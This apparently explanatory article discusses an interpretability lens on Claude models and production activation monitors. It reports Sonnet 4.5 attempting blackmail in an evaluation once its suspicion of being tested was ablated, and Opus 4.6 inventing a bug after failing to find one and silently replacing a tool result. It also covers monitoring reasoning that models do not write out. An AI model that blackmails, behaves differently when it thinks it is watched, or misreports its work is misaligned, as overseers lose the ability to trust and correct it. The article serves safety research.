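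### Removing the suspicion of a test

Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to the blackmail evaluation too, this time with Sonnet 4.5. The readout included words such as "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt, and "leverage" and "scandal" while the model read the emails about the affair. The researchers then removed the directions for 28 words and word fragments like "fake" and "fictional", and ran each of six versions of the scenario 30 times. The share of responses in which the model called the situation a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 of 180 runs to 13 of 180.

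This goes further than the descriptions of Opus 4.6, because removing the supposed belief changed what the model did. It is still uncertain which belief the edit removed, since the list included "fake", "sham" and "fals". The edit may have weakened the model's idea of deceit in general, as well as its suspicion of a test. In most of the altered runs, the model still refused on the ground that blackmail is wrong.

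Single words from the lens are often ambiguous. When Opus 4.6 silently replaced a tool's wrong result with the right one, the lens showed "hiding" before the result came back. Gurnee and colleagues attribute the word to the instructions, which had described tool calls as private, though it could also be read as a sign of a plan to deceive.

The lens also helps to explain the reports of injected thoughts. When the researchers injected nothing but made Sonnet 4.5 begin its answer by claiming to have detected an injected thought, the word it was most likely to name was "elephant", which was already among the top words in the lens while the model was reading the question. Injecting the vector for "lightning" at that point made it report lightning instead. So even when the model is wrong that a thought was injected, the word it names can accurately reflect something in its activations. Disabling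 the 1% of attention heads that best relay J-space contents between tokens cut the rate of correct reports from 0.54 to 0.09, while disabling random heads did not reduce it.

### Emotion concepts

Some words that appear in the lens name emotions. When Opus 4.6 was asked to find a bug in a program and failed, it decided to invent one, and "panic" appeared at the comma where it changed course. *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (Anthropic, 2026) investigates what lies behind the emotional behaviour that language models sometimes show. Gurnee and colleagues list desperation among the concepts that a model's vectors can encode.

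A vector for panic could carry information about a situation and affect what the model does next, which would meet two of the criteria. It is harder to say whether the vector represents the assistant's state, the feelings of somebody in the text, or the fact that a situation is alarming. One result suggests that such states are not specific to the model itself. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active lens vectors at each token in some of the middle layers, Claude's accounts of its own experience became flat and mechanical, and so did its accounts of a person opening a letter from someone they had not heard from in years. The misrepresentation criterion can't be applied until it is clear what the vector represents, because "panic" might be true of the person and false of the assistant.

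### Monitors in production

Anthropic wants these tools partly because written reasoning is becoming a less complete guide to what models do. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and that OpenAI has found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The post, from 3 December, gives the team's reasons for moving from its long-standing aim of fully explaining a network's mechanisms to safety work that could bring benefits within 18 months. Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

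The compute a readout needs affects whether it can run all the time. A natural language autoencoder writes about 500 tokens to describe each activation, which is too many to run it on every token a model produces. A lens needs only a matrix multiplication, and *Anthropic's J-Lens A Research Engineer's Analysis* found that watching for a small set of words adds almost no compute to text generation. According to Lindsey, Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but these tools are not yet reliable enough to be the primary line of defence.
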